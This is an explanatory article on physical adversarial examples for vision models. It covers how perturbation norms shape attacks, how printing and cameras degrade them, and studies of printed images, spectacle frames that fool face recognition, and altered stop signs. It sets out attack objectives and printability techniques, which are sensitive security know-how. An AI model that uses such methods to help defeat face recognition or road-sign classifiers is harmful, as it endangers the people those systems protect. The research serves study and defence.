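# Physical adversarial examples for vision systems and how perturbation norms affect their detectability

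## What a perturbation norm measures, and what changes when the image is printed

A physical adversarial example is a printed or fabricated change to an object that makes a computer vision model misclassify the object when a camera sees it. The subject grew out of adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change an image file so slightly that a person saw no difference, but a neural network that had classified the original correctly gave the altered file another label. The altered file is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation, written δ. From 2016 on, researchers printed such images, and later made stickers, spectacle frames and solid objects, to test whether the effect survives outside the computer. The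 effect can survive, though the digital method usually needs changes first.

A digital attack keeps the perturbation δ small as measured by a norm, which is a single number computed from the changes to all the pixels. Several norms are in use, and the choice largely determines whether the perturbation appears as a few strong spots or as a faint haze over the whole picture. This matters for physical attacks because spots and haze differ greatly in how they print, how a camera records them and how a passer-by sees them.

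### The classifier and the attack

An image enters a model as a list of numbers x, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image, usually scaled from 0 (no intensity) to 1 (full intensity). Inception v3, a Google image classifier used in many of these experiments, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. A classifier is a function f that turns x into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Researchers treat these numbers as probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the label.

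The loss J(f(x), y) is a number that is low when the classifier gives class y a high probability and high when it does not. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient with little computation.

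An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it assign a particular class t that the attacker chose in advance. This difference affects what a success rate means. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a Siberian husky labeled as an Alaskan malamute, another sled dog, which is easy and fairly harmless.

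Nearly all the basic methods assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters and can therefore compute the gradient directly. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) defend this assumption as conservative, because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack it, and try the result on the real target, which is called a transfer attack.

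### A limit or a price

The cleanest statement of the problem asks for the smallest δ that changes the label to t while x + δ stays a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Optimisers cope badly with it. The label either flips or stays put, so a δ that almost works looks no better to the search than a δ that is nowhere near. Researchers therefore put the loss in place of the label and control the size of δ in one of two ways. The norm bound is a hard limit ε:

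minimise J(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

(For an untargeted attack, maximise J(f(x + δ), y) for the correct class y instead.) The norm penalty sets a price λ on each unit of size:

minimise J(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖ₚ

The subscript p identifies the norm. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) start from the penalty form in their study of road signs, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Carlini and Wagner apply their weight c to the loss term rather than to the norm, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1/c.

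If δ* is the best solution under a penalty, it is also the best solution under a bound ε equal to its own norm, for any loss. Any other perturbation within that bound is no larger than δ*, so if it also had a lower loss, it would have been a better solution under the penalty too. In the other direction, there is a general guarantee that a given ε has a matching λ only when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and the loss of a neural network is not.

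In practice, the larger difference is that ε has a meaning one can state in advance ("no pixel moves by more than 2%"), while λ has none, so the attacker has to search for a value. Carlini and Wagner searched for their weight, c, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. They settled on a binary search for the smallest c that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

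### The four norms and the patterns they favour

L0 counts the pixels that δ changes, regardless of the size of the changes. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but researchers call it one. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L∞ is the largest absolute change.

The pattern each norm favours depends on how it measures the size of a change. Under L1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm at any pixel, so the attacker puts it all where the gradient is steepest, producing one or a few strong spots. L2 is based on the sum of squared changes, so a second unit on the same pixel adds more to that sum than the first. The attacker therefore spreads the change in proportion to the gradient, making it strong where the model is sensitive and weak elsewhere. Under L∞,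 only the largest change counts, so once one pixel has moved by ε, the others can move by ε without increasing the norm. The attacker moves them all, producing a faint change everywhere. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) derives all three patterns from the same gradient, as the steepest step available inside each norm's ball (the set of perturbations no larger than ε).

A more general result underlies them, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out in textbook form. To a first approximation, the most that a perturbation of Lp size ε can add to the loss is ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The limit for an L∞ attack therefore depends on the gradient's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The limit for an L1 attack depends on the L∞ norm, which is the largest of those values, and the limit for an L2 attack depends on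 the L2 norm.

The field's best-known method, the fast gradient sign method, uses the L∞ norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it. The method sets δ = ε · sign(gradient), which moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε in a single step.

The norm also affects whether a bound or a penalty is workable. An L∞ bound is easy to enforce by clipping every change to the range from −ε to ε. Carlini and Wagner explain that L∞ works poorly as a penalty because it applies only to the largest change. If one pixel has moved by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the penalty shrinks the larger change and lets the smaller one grow, and on the next step the two trade places. The search oscillates without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalized every change above a threshold, which they lowered by 10% each round. For L0, which has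 no useful gradient, they ran their L2 attack repeatedly and after each run froze the pixel that contributed least.

L1 offers an easier route to sparse changes. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, describe it as a convex stand-in for L0, and they add an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where f is a loss that stops falling once the target class leads by a set margin, and β is the price on the L1 part. Their algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step and then looks at each pixel separately. If the pixel has moved by β or less from its original value, the algorithm puts it back. If it has moved further, the algorithm shrinks the change by β. Weak changes therefore disappear during the optimisation, while there is still time for the remaining pixels to make up for them.

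The same perturbation can have quite different reported sizes in different papers, because papers scale pixel values and define distances differently. Carlini and Wagner scale pixel values from 0 to 1. For L0, they count a changed pixel once, no matter how many of its three colour values change, whereas an older L0 attack counts each colour value separately. *Foolbox* (2017), the documentation of a software library for testing models, defines a mean absolute distance, which is L1 divided by the number of values.

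### An illustration with four pixels

In this invented example, a classifier computes one linear score from a four-pixel image, using the weights (4, −2, 1, −1). The label flips when the score rises by 8. Pixel values are in arbitrary units and, for now, can change by any amount.

Under L∞ every pixel moves by the same amount in the direction of its weight's sign. A move of 1 adds 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 to the score, so the smallest solution is (1, −1, 1, −1). Under L2 the change is proportional to the weights. The squared weights add up to 22, and multiplying the weights by 8/22 gives about (1.45, −0.73, 0.36, −0.36). This is the shortest path from the image to the decision boundary, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula for any linear classifier. Under L1 the whole change goes to the first pixel, where each unit adds 4 to the score, so the solution is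 (2, 0, 0, 0). L0 alone does not give a unique solution. Changing one pixel is enough, but a change of 2 to the first pixel has the same L0 norm as a change of −8 to the last.

All three solutions raise the score by exactly 8 in the file, and each is the smallest under its own norm. Compared with the L∞ solution, the L1 solution's largest change is twice as big, but its summed change is half as big.

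An image can change before it reaches the classifier. The table shows how much of the 8 points remains after each of three such changes, applied separately.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | Camera loses every change below 1.2 | Blur averages pixels 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | First pixel has room for a change of only 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| L2 | (1.45, −0.73, 0.36, −0.36) | 5.8 | 0.7 | 8 |
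| L1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The insensitive camera erases the L∞ solution, because each of its changes has size 1, and leaves the L1 solution intact. It records the L2 solution's large change to the first pixel but misses the other three. Blur weakens all three solutions. In the L∞ solution, neighbouring pixels change by equal amounts in opposite directions, so blurring cancels the changes. The L1 solution's single spot spreads over two pixels whose weights have opposite signs, so it loses most of its effect. The limit on the first pixel hurts only the L1 solution, since the other two change that pixel by at most 1.45. An L1 attacker who knows about the limit can compensate with (1.5, −1, 0, 0), which raises the summed change from 2 to 2.5.

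Whether strong spots survive printing better than faint changes depends on the camera's threshold and on which pixels the blur averages. If the threshold is lowered from 1.2 to 0.9, the L∞ solution keeps all 8 points, while the L2 solution still keeps only 5.8. If the blur instead averages pixels 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, it mixes pixels that moved in the same direction, and the order reverses, with L∞ keeping 8 points, L2 about 6.2 and L1 only 5. The effect of blur depends on whether neighbouring changes agree in sign. None of the four norms measures this, since shuffling the entries of δ across the image leaves them all unchanged.

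Values of λ do not carry over from one norm to another, as the same four pixels show. Suppose the attacker minimises the shortfall from 8 points plus λ times the norm. Each unit of norm gains the attacker at most 4 points under L1, about 4.7 under L2 and 8 under L∞. The attacker applies the full perturbation if λ is below that figure and leaves the image unchanged if λ is above it. At λ = 4.5, the L1 attacker leaves the image unchanged, while the L2 and L∞ attackers apply the full perturbation.

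### What a linear model of four pixels cannot show

The norm's greatest omission is the image's dimension, the number of values it contains. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that if the weights of a linear score have average magnitude m, an L∞ change of size ε over n values can move the score by εmn. The largest change to any value stays at ε as the image grows, but the effect on the score increases with n. In an image of 268,203 values, changing every value by one step in 255 can shift a linear score as much as driving about 1,050 average values from black to full intensity. In the four-pixel example, the L∞ solution needed changes half as large as the L1 spot, but in a real image they can be hundreds of times smaller. This effect depends on the direction of the perturbation. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel on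 average.

When Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes, the largest change their L∞ attack made to any pixel value averaged 0.006, about one and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Their L0 attack changed 410 pixels on average, which is under half a percent of the image but far more than the single pixel in the illustration. A real pixel reaches black or full intensity before changing it alone is enough to fool the classifier.

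A linear score also has no curvature, because its weights are the same everywhere. The gradient of a neural network changes as the image changes, so a solution computed at the original image may be wrong at the perturbed one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, citing the success of their one-step method. Carlini and Wagner found that the raw score of the target class follows a nearly straight line from original to adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9, on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite at a finer scale. The networks it examines consist of many small linear pieces, the original and the adversarial example lie on different pieces, and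 the direction of the fast gradient sign method crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

I.e., the strict version fails. The rougher version may well survive, since a path made of many short segments can still run nearly straight. What one can fairly take from the linear picture is the kind of pattern each norm favours, and not the exact perturbation. Practice agrees with this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues solve the linear problem, move the image, recompute the gradient and solve it again until the label flips, and they report perturbations about five times smaller than those of the one-step method. (They measure both in L2, which the one-step method does not try to keep small, so some of that advantage comes from the yardstick.)

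### Four obstacles between the file and the camera

Each mishap in the table has a physical counterpart. Eykholt and colleagues sorted the difficulties into four kinds, using the example of a camera in a car approaching a road sign.

1. Conditions change. The distance and angle between camera and sign vary all the time, and so do light and weather, and there may be dirt on the lens or on the sign.
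2. The attacker does not control the background. Digital attacks alter every pixel of the image, including those behind the object, but nobody can repaint the street behind a sign, and the street looks different from each position anyway.
3. Sensors have limits. A change that is faint enough to escape a person may also be too faint for the camera to record.
4. Fabrication is imperfect. Every colour in the perturbation has to be one that can exist in print, and a printer reproduces even those colours with some error.

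Changing viewing conditions make it hard to define a single norm for a printed perturbation. In a file, δ is one fixed list of numbers. On an object, the same printed pattern produces a different list in every view, where a view is an image taken at a particular distance, angle, lighting and camera setting. The norm of the printed design does not exactly describe any of these lists. From 2017 on, the standard response was to optimise one pattern against the average loss over many views.

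The L∞ pattern loses the most when the background can't be changed, because it relies on small contributions from across the whole image. If pixels 3 and 4 of the illustration were background, the L∞ solution would keep 6 of its 8 points, the L2 solution about 7.3, and the L1 solution all 8.

Image files also limit precision, though less severely than sensors do. An ordinary file stores 256 levels per value, and Goodfellow and colleagues start from the premise that a sensible classifier should ignore any change too small for the file or the sensor to record. Rounding to whole levels rarely matters for a fast gradient sign attack that changes pixels by a tenth of the range, but it could spoil the much smaller perturbations that Carlini and Wagner produced. When it did, they repaired the result by searching through neighbouring levels one pixel at a time. An attacker cannot repair a printed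 pattern this way, because they control what goes to the printer but not the level the camera finally records.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on scanned paper, lists some ways that printing and scanning destroy a perturbation: dithering (a printer imitates grey with a scatter of ink dots), misalignment in the scanner, and shifts in the intensity range. Dithering and misalignment act somewhat like the blur in the table. A shifted range, or a printer gamut that lacks the colour in question, acts like the first pixel with too little room. In that study, a larger ε did not always do more damage after printing, which surprised the researchers. They note that their attacks did not account for printer and scanner noise.

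*AdvScene* (2026) still calls robustness to viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensing noise a central challenge for physical attacks.

The most direct evidence on whether the choice of norm matters in print, as the illustration suggests, comes from *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), which tested 144,000 printed and scanned adversarial examples made with six attacks under different norms. An L1 attack was the most effective in print against three of the four models, and the attacks that did best on paper were not the ones that did best in the digital file. This fits the column of the table in which the camera drops weak changes. But the paper also found that scans that reproduced the digital perturbation more faithfully were not more successful, so the survival of δ, which is all the table measures, is evidently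 only part of what determines whether a printed attack succeeds.

### Noticed by whom

Papers on adversarial examples use "detectable" in two senses. Carlini and Wagner describe the ε of the fast gradient sign method as small enough to be undetectable, meaning invisible to the eye. Chen and colleagues use "detection methods" to mean statistical tests that a program runs to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. A perturbation can be detectable in one sense but not the other.

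Wiyatno and colleagues call an adversarial example imperceptible when a person cannot see the change, and inconspicuous when the change may be visible but does not look suspicious. A norm has some bearing on whether a change is imperceptible but almost none on whether it is inconspicuous, because suspicion depends on what the change looks like and where it is. Eykholt and colleagues aimed for inconspicuous changes, using black and white stickers that resemble graffiti and whose L∞ norm is about as large as possible. Readers sometimes confuse imperceptibility with the weaker standard that people can still read the image. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel of MNIST digits by a quarter of the full range, which raised a simple classifier's error in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. As they remarked, people read such images without difficulty, but people can also easily see that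 the images have been altered.

Carlini and Wagner judged their own digit images by eye. Almost all the L2 results looked identical to the originals, most of the L∞ results did too, and the L0 results were visibly altered. One would expect this order, because faint changes are harder to see than strong spots. But it reflects only two people's impressions of small grey digits, and they acknowledge that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive. Other researchers have tested how well norms predict what groups of human viewers notice, including in several studies from 2018 on.

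A detection program works on the recorded pixel values and can in principle find regularities that no person would see, but Chen and colleagues cite a test in which ten detection methods all failed against Carlini and Wagner's attack. A program may also fail to flag a sticker that every pedestrian notices, if none of its checks cover stickers.

A perturbation norm measures the distance between an original image and its altered version, but outside the laboratory only the altered version exists. A person looking at a sign compares it with a general idea of what signs look like, including scratches and graffiti, and a detector compares its input with statistics it learned from ordinary images. The person sees the object itself, perhaps from close by, while the detector gets only what the camera recorded. The detector cannot find a change too faint for the camera to record, but such a change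 does not affect the classifier either. A physical perturbation must therefore be strong enough to survive printing and be recorded by the camera, a minimum that digital perturbations do not have, and at that strength a person standing in front of the object may already be able to see it.

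## 2016: printed photographs, spectacle frames and the first printability terms

Two groups printed adversarial examples in 2016, under nearly opposite restrictions. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, changed every pixel of a picture slightly and printed the result with no special preparation. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, published that October, changed only the pixels covered by a pair of spectacle frames, but by any amount. They also added terms to the objective that favour patterns a printer and a camera can reproduce. Roughly speaking, the first attack limits the perturbation's L∞ norm and the second limits its L0 norm.

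### Printing a small L∞ perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with three methods, all under an L∞ bound ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16 is about 6% of the range. The "fast" method is the single-step fast gradient sign method. The basic iterative method takes steps of size 1, recomputes the gradient after each step, and clips pixel values to stay within ε of the original. Both are untargeted. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps towards the class the model considered least probable for the clean image, so a successful attack causes a gross mistake, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

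On digital images, attacks that take many small steps work much better than those that take one large step. At ε = 16, the model correctly classified 36.3% of a random sample after the single-step fast attack, but only 1.0% of another sample after the iterative least-likely-class attack.

The researchers then printed clean and altered pictures side by side on an office printer, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet, and photographed the sheets with a phone. They held the phone by hand, roughly square to the page, in normal indoor light. A program located the QR codes, corrected the perspective, cropped out each picture and passed it to the model. This setup tests the printer and the camera more than the viewing conditions, because the attacker controls each picture's background, which is also printed, and the program undoes most of the change in angle.

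To measure what the process does to an attack, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate:

d = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x_adv)) · C(T(x_adv)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x_adv))

C is 1 if the model labels an image correctly and 0 otherwise, x_adv is the altered version of x, and T is the transformation, in this case printing, photographing and cropping. The denominator is the number of images on which the attack fooled the model when it was given the digital file, and the numerator is how many of those the model labels correctly from the photograph. The formula doesn't distinguish between wrong labels, so a least-likely-class attack can count as surviving even if the model doesn't give the photograph the target label.

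Each experiment used 102 images. In the average case, the researchers chose them at random. In the preselected case, they kept only images that the model classified correctly when clean and misclassified when altered. The altered version also had to leave the correct class out of the model's top five predictions and give the top prediction at least 80% confidence. This imitates an attacker who can test the image files before choosing which to print. The table gives the destruction rates for the model's top prediction.

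| Method and images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, average | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Fast, preselected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, average | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative, preselected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class, average | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class, preselected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

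Photographs of the clean pictures serve as a control, since printing alone causes some mistakes. In the preselected experiment with the fast method at ε = 16, the model correctly classified 81.8% of the clean photographs and 5.1% of the altered ones, so the attack remained almost fully effective. With the least-likely-class method at ε = 2, it correctly classified 92.2% of the clean photographs and 93.1% of the altered ones, so the attack had no measurable effect.

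The average-case rates are less precise because they include only images whose digital versions fooled the model. For the fast method, that is roughly 35 to 50 images per experiment, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. Kurakin and colleagues also correctly estimate that an attacker using the fast method at ε = 16 on random pictures could expect the model to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs. In the same experiment, however, the model misclassified a fifth of the clean photographs, so the perturbation accounts for about 43 percentage points of the error rate.

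Under a stricter test, an attack succeeds only if the correct class is not among the model's top five guesses. The fast attack still succeeded in about 60% of the preselected photographs at ε = 16, but in only 29% at ε = 8.

### Why the cruder perturbation survived

At every ε and in both sets of images, printing weakened the fast method least and the least-likely-class method most. Before printing, the least-likely-class method was the strongest attack and the fast method the weakest. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

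A plausible explanation is that the fast method uses only the gradient at the clean image, whereas an iterative method recomputes it after each change to the image. The later steps are therefore tuned to the pixel values that the earlier steps produced, and the camera does not reproduce those values exactly.

Preselection offers some support for this explanation. Choosing images that the model misclassified with high confidence made the fast attack more durable at every ε, but it made both iterative attacks less durable. The researchers, who had not expected this, concluded that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" that do not survive being photographed.

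They also applied simpler distortions to 1,000 images in software, with ε fixed at 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and under 20% of the least-likely-class ones, but blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the iterative examples. Changing the brightness shifts neighbouring pixels together, which mostly preserves the differences between them, whereas blur and compression remove fine detail.

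Within each method, a larger ε generally helped adversarial examples survive printing, but ε was a poor predictor of survival across methods. In the preselected case, printing destroyed 49.5% of the fast examples at ε = 2 and 87.5% of the least-likely-class examples at ε = 16, even though the second bound was eight times as large. The bound limits how far each pixel moves, but not how delicate the resulting pattern is. An attack that searches for the smallest possible norm may therefore do especially badly in print. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack on the same model, for instance, needed changes that were on average below the smallest ε in the table.

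Kurakin and colleagues stopped at ε = 16 because they judged that people would see such perturbations as slight noise, if they noticed them at all, but they did not test this on viewers. They also showed some printed pictures to a demonstration phone app that used a different model. The app misclassified these too, but they report no success rate for this transfer attack. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the print test with six images and again found that attacks computed only for the digital image lost some of their effect when printed.

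### From the whole face to a pair of frames

Sharif and colleagues also began with faint perturbations. They attacked face-recognition networks digitally, allowing changes anywhere on the face, and succeeded in every attempt, with an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel. But when they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 levels per pixel, over 13 times as large. They concluded that such a faint change would probably fail even if somebody could apply it to a face.

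The comparison is suggestive, but Kurakin and colleagues' results show that it isn't conclusive. In their tests, changes of at most two levels made with the fast method survived an office printer about half the time. An average error also combines a colour shift across the whole page, which an attack can often tolerate, with irregular errors that break up the pattern. However, Sharif and colleagues used gradient descent with up to 300 steps, so their faint perturbations were presumably closer to the fragile ones that iterative methods produce.

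Their solution was to give up faintness and restrict the area. The frames cover about 6.5% of the face image, and their colours can be anything. A wearer can use them for "dodging", an untargeted attack in which the model takes the wearer for anyone else, or for "impersonation", a targeted attack in which it must name one chosen person t. For impersonation, the objective is:

minimise Σ_{x ∈ X} J(f(x + δ), t) + κ₁ · TV(δ) + κ₂ · NPS(δ)

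X is a set of photographs of the wearer without the frames. Summing the loss over all of them forces a single pattern to work across small changes in pose and expression. The researchers also shifted and rotated the frames slightly at each step of the optimisation, because real glasses move on the face. For dodging, the first term becomes minus the loss for the wearer's own identity. TV is total variation, NPS is the non-printability score, and κ₁ and κ₂ weight them, as λ weights a norm penalty.

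The objective contains no norm of δ at all. (The notation x + δ is loose here. The frames hide the face behind them, so within the frames δ is the printed colour itself.)

### The smoothness term

Total variation adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

TV(δ) = Σ_{i,j} √[(δ_{i,j} − δ_{i+1,j})² + (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i,j+1})²]

Sharif and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a perturbation's total variation low. Natural images consist largely of patches in which colour changes gradually, so a smooth pattern looks more plausible. Cameras are also unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately.

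A pixel norm cannot measure how smooth a perturbation is. For example, the perturbations (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2), each added to a strip of four equally grey pixels, both have an L0 norm of 4, an L1 norm of 0.8, an L2 norm of 0.4 and an L∞ norm of 0.2. Their total variation (TV) along the strip differs, at 0.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second. A blur that averages pixels 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 leaves the first perturbation intact and removes the second. TV does not measure size, since adding 0.4 to all four pixels gives a TV of zero.

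### The colour term

If P is a list of printable colours, each given by its red, green and blue values, the score of a pixel with colour p̂ is the product of its distances to every colour on the list:

NPS(p̂) = ∏_{p ∈ P} |p̂ − p|

The score of a whole pattern is the sum over its pixels.

Suppose the list holds an olive (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and a light blue (0.5, 0.8, 0.9), and the optimiser proposes a mid grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The grey differs from the olive by 0.4 in one channel, so the distance between them is 0.4. It differs from the light blue by 0.3 and 0.4 in two channels, so that distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

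If the optimiser now lowers the blue channel by 0.4, the pixel becomes the listed olive. Its distance to the olive is then zero, so the product of the distances is also zero, however far the pixel is from the light blue. This is desirable because a pixel needs to match only one printable colour. A sum of distances would fall only from 0.90 to 0.85, because the olive is far from the light blue.

Raising the blue channel by 0.4 instead gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), with distances of 0.8 and 0.3 and a score of 0.24. Both changes are the same size under all four norms, but the first produces a printable colour and this one makes the score worse.

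The size of the product depends heavily on the length of the list and on the scale of the colour values. On the 0-to-1 scale, a colour at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 listed colours scores less than one billionth. Scores are therefore comparable only within one list, and a weight κ₂ that works for one palette may be useless for another.

Sharif and colleagues built their list of printable colours by printing a palette of evenly spaced colours covering a fifth of the colour space, then photographing it. The photograph yielded at least 10,000 distinct colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones to save computation. Because they took the colours from a photograph, the list reflects the camera and lighting as well as the ink.

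They also corrected for the printer's errors in reproducing printable colours. They recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour requested, and for every pixel they requested the colour whose printed result was closest to the intended one.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists the two terms among the field's widely used techniques for making physical attacks robust. Later studies have typically computed the score against a generic set of colours, but Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured their printer's gamut instead in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*.

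The 2016 tests used both terms together with a single choice of weights, because a full optimisation took more than four hours, so they do not show how much each term contributed. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same team, provides some evidence on colour. The team fitted a statistical model to their photographs of people wearing adversarial frames. Going from the lowest to the highest non-printability score multiplied the odds of a misreading by 0.34, which would turn an even chance into about one in four. This is a correlation across different frames, but it is consistent with the term's assumption that hard-to-print colours make the attack less likely to work.

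### Three people wearing the frames

In 2016 the first three authors, Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer, wore the printed frames themselves. They tested the frames on two networks adapted from an existing face recogniser, one trained to tell apart 10 people and the other 143. Both networks were about 97% accurate on ordinary photographs. They chose each impersonation target at random and took 30 to 50 photographs per session.

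The bracketed figures in the table are success rates when the system accepts an identification only above a confidence threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

| Wearer | Dodging, 10 people | Dodging, 143 people | Impersonation, 10 people | Impersonation, 143 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 100% | 100% | 87.9% (48.5%) | 100% (100%) |
| Bhagavatula | 97.2% | 100% | 88.0% (75.0%) | 16.2% (0%) |
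| Sharif | 80.0%, larger frames | 100% | 16.1% (0%), larger frames | 100% (100%) |

Dodging was much more reliable than impersonation, which either worked most of the time or mostly failed, depending on the pair of faces. The exception was Sharif, who did not dodge the smaller network in a single photograph with the ordinary frames and needed frames covering 10% of the image. The authors guess that he was the only person in that network's training data who wore glasses, so that glasses of any kind had become evidence that the face was his.

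Sharif and colleagues wanted the frames to be inconspicuous, and reasoned that they could be because people commonly wear glasses. They acknowledged in 2016 that only a study with human subjects could establish this, and they ran one for the 2019 paper. They showed 301 people flat pictures of frame patterns, half of them real designs and half generated by an algorithm, and asked which were which. Participants marked the real designs as real 61% of the time, and marked the patterns that the 2016 method had generated for printing as real 34% of the time. Because participants were asked to look for generated patterns, the study was a harder test for the attacker than a passer-by's glance.

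The same paper tried bounding the L∞ norm of the change to the frames, in digital tests without the smoothness and colour terms. With a bound of 0.12 of the full range, measured from a solid-coloured frame, dodging succeeded in only 37 to 85% of attempts, depending on the network, and impersonation in at most 13%. Success returned to roughly the unbounded level only when the researchers relaxed the bound to 0.47. Participants marked those patterns as real 30% of the time, compared with 31% for unbounded patterns. A bound loose enough for the attack to work therefore did not make the patterns look more real, at least when they started from a solid-coloured frame.

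### Near-frontal views and steady light

Sharif and colleagues took all their photographs of the 2016 spectacle frames in a room without outside windows. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. Sharif and colleagues said that a street camera would be a harder case.

In 2019 they made new frames by the 2016 method and had the wearers move their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Dodging now succeeded in 67% of video frames on average and impersonation in 31%. Six of the twelve impersonation attempts never succeeded. Sharif again did worst and never dodged three of the four networks. Head movement may not explain the whole drop, because the team had trained these networks on faces with artificial glasses added, which makes them harder to fool.

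The 2016 method also did so poorly under varying light in informal trials that the team left it out of their lighting experiment. They instead tested a newer method that simulates, during optimisation, how brightness affects the frames' colours. When they removed that simulation, Sharif's average dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

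## 2017: averaging the loss over many views

In the 2016 experiments, the camera stayed roughly where the attacker wanted it. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera defeats such attacks. A car approaching a stop sign records it at many sizes and angles. If a printed perturbation works only within a small range of distances, the car misclassifies the sign in only a few frames, and a running majority vote over the frames gives the right answer.

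### Stop signs at two distances

To test this, Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car, cropped out the signs and computed perturbations against two models. They used 100 of the signs to attack YOLO, an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. They used another 30 to attack a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and an older penalty attack named after its optimiser, L-BFGS. For the fast method they set ε to 51 of the 255 levels, more than three times the largest value that Kurakin and colleagues had printed.

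They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The sheets are much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to a few metres on a road. The table gives the destruction rates, meaning the share of attacks that stopped working once printed and photographed.

| Attack | Detector, 0.5 m | Detector, 1.5 m | Classifier, 0.5 m | Classifier, 1.5 m |
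|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 78% | 82% | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative | 32% | 86% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on the detector shows the effect of distance most clearly. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of the altered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference.

The fast attack on the classifier, by contrast, worked much better from farther away. Lu and colleagues attributed this to its coarser pattern, which a camera can still make out at 1.5 metres, and concluded that each perturbation has a distance at which it works best. The samples are small. The published percentages match fractions of the clean signs that the model recognised in photographs from the same distance, which would be nine signs for the classifier at 1.5 metres.

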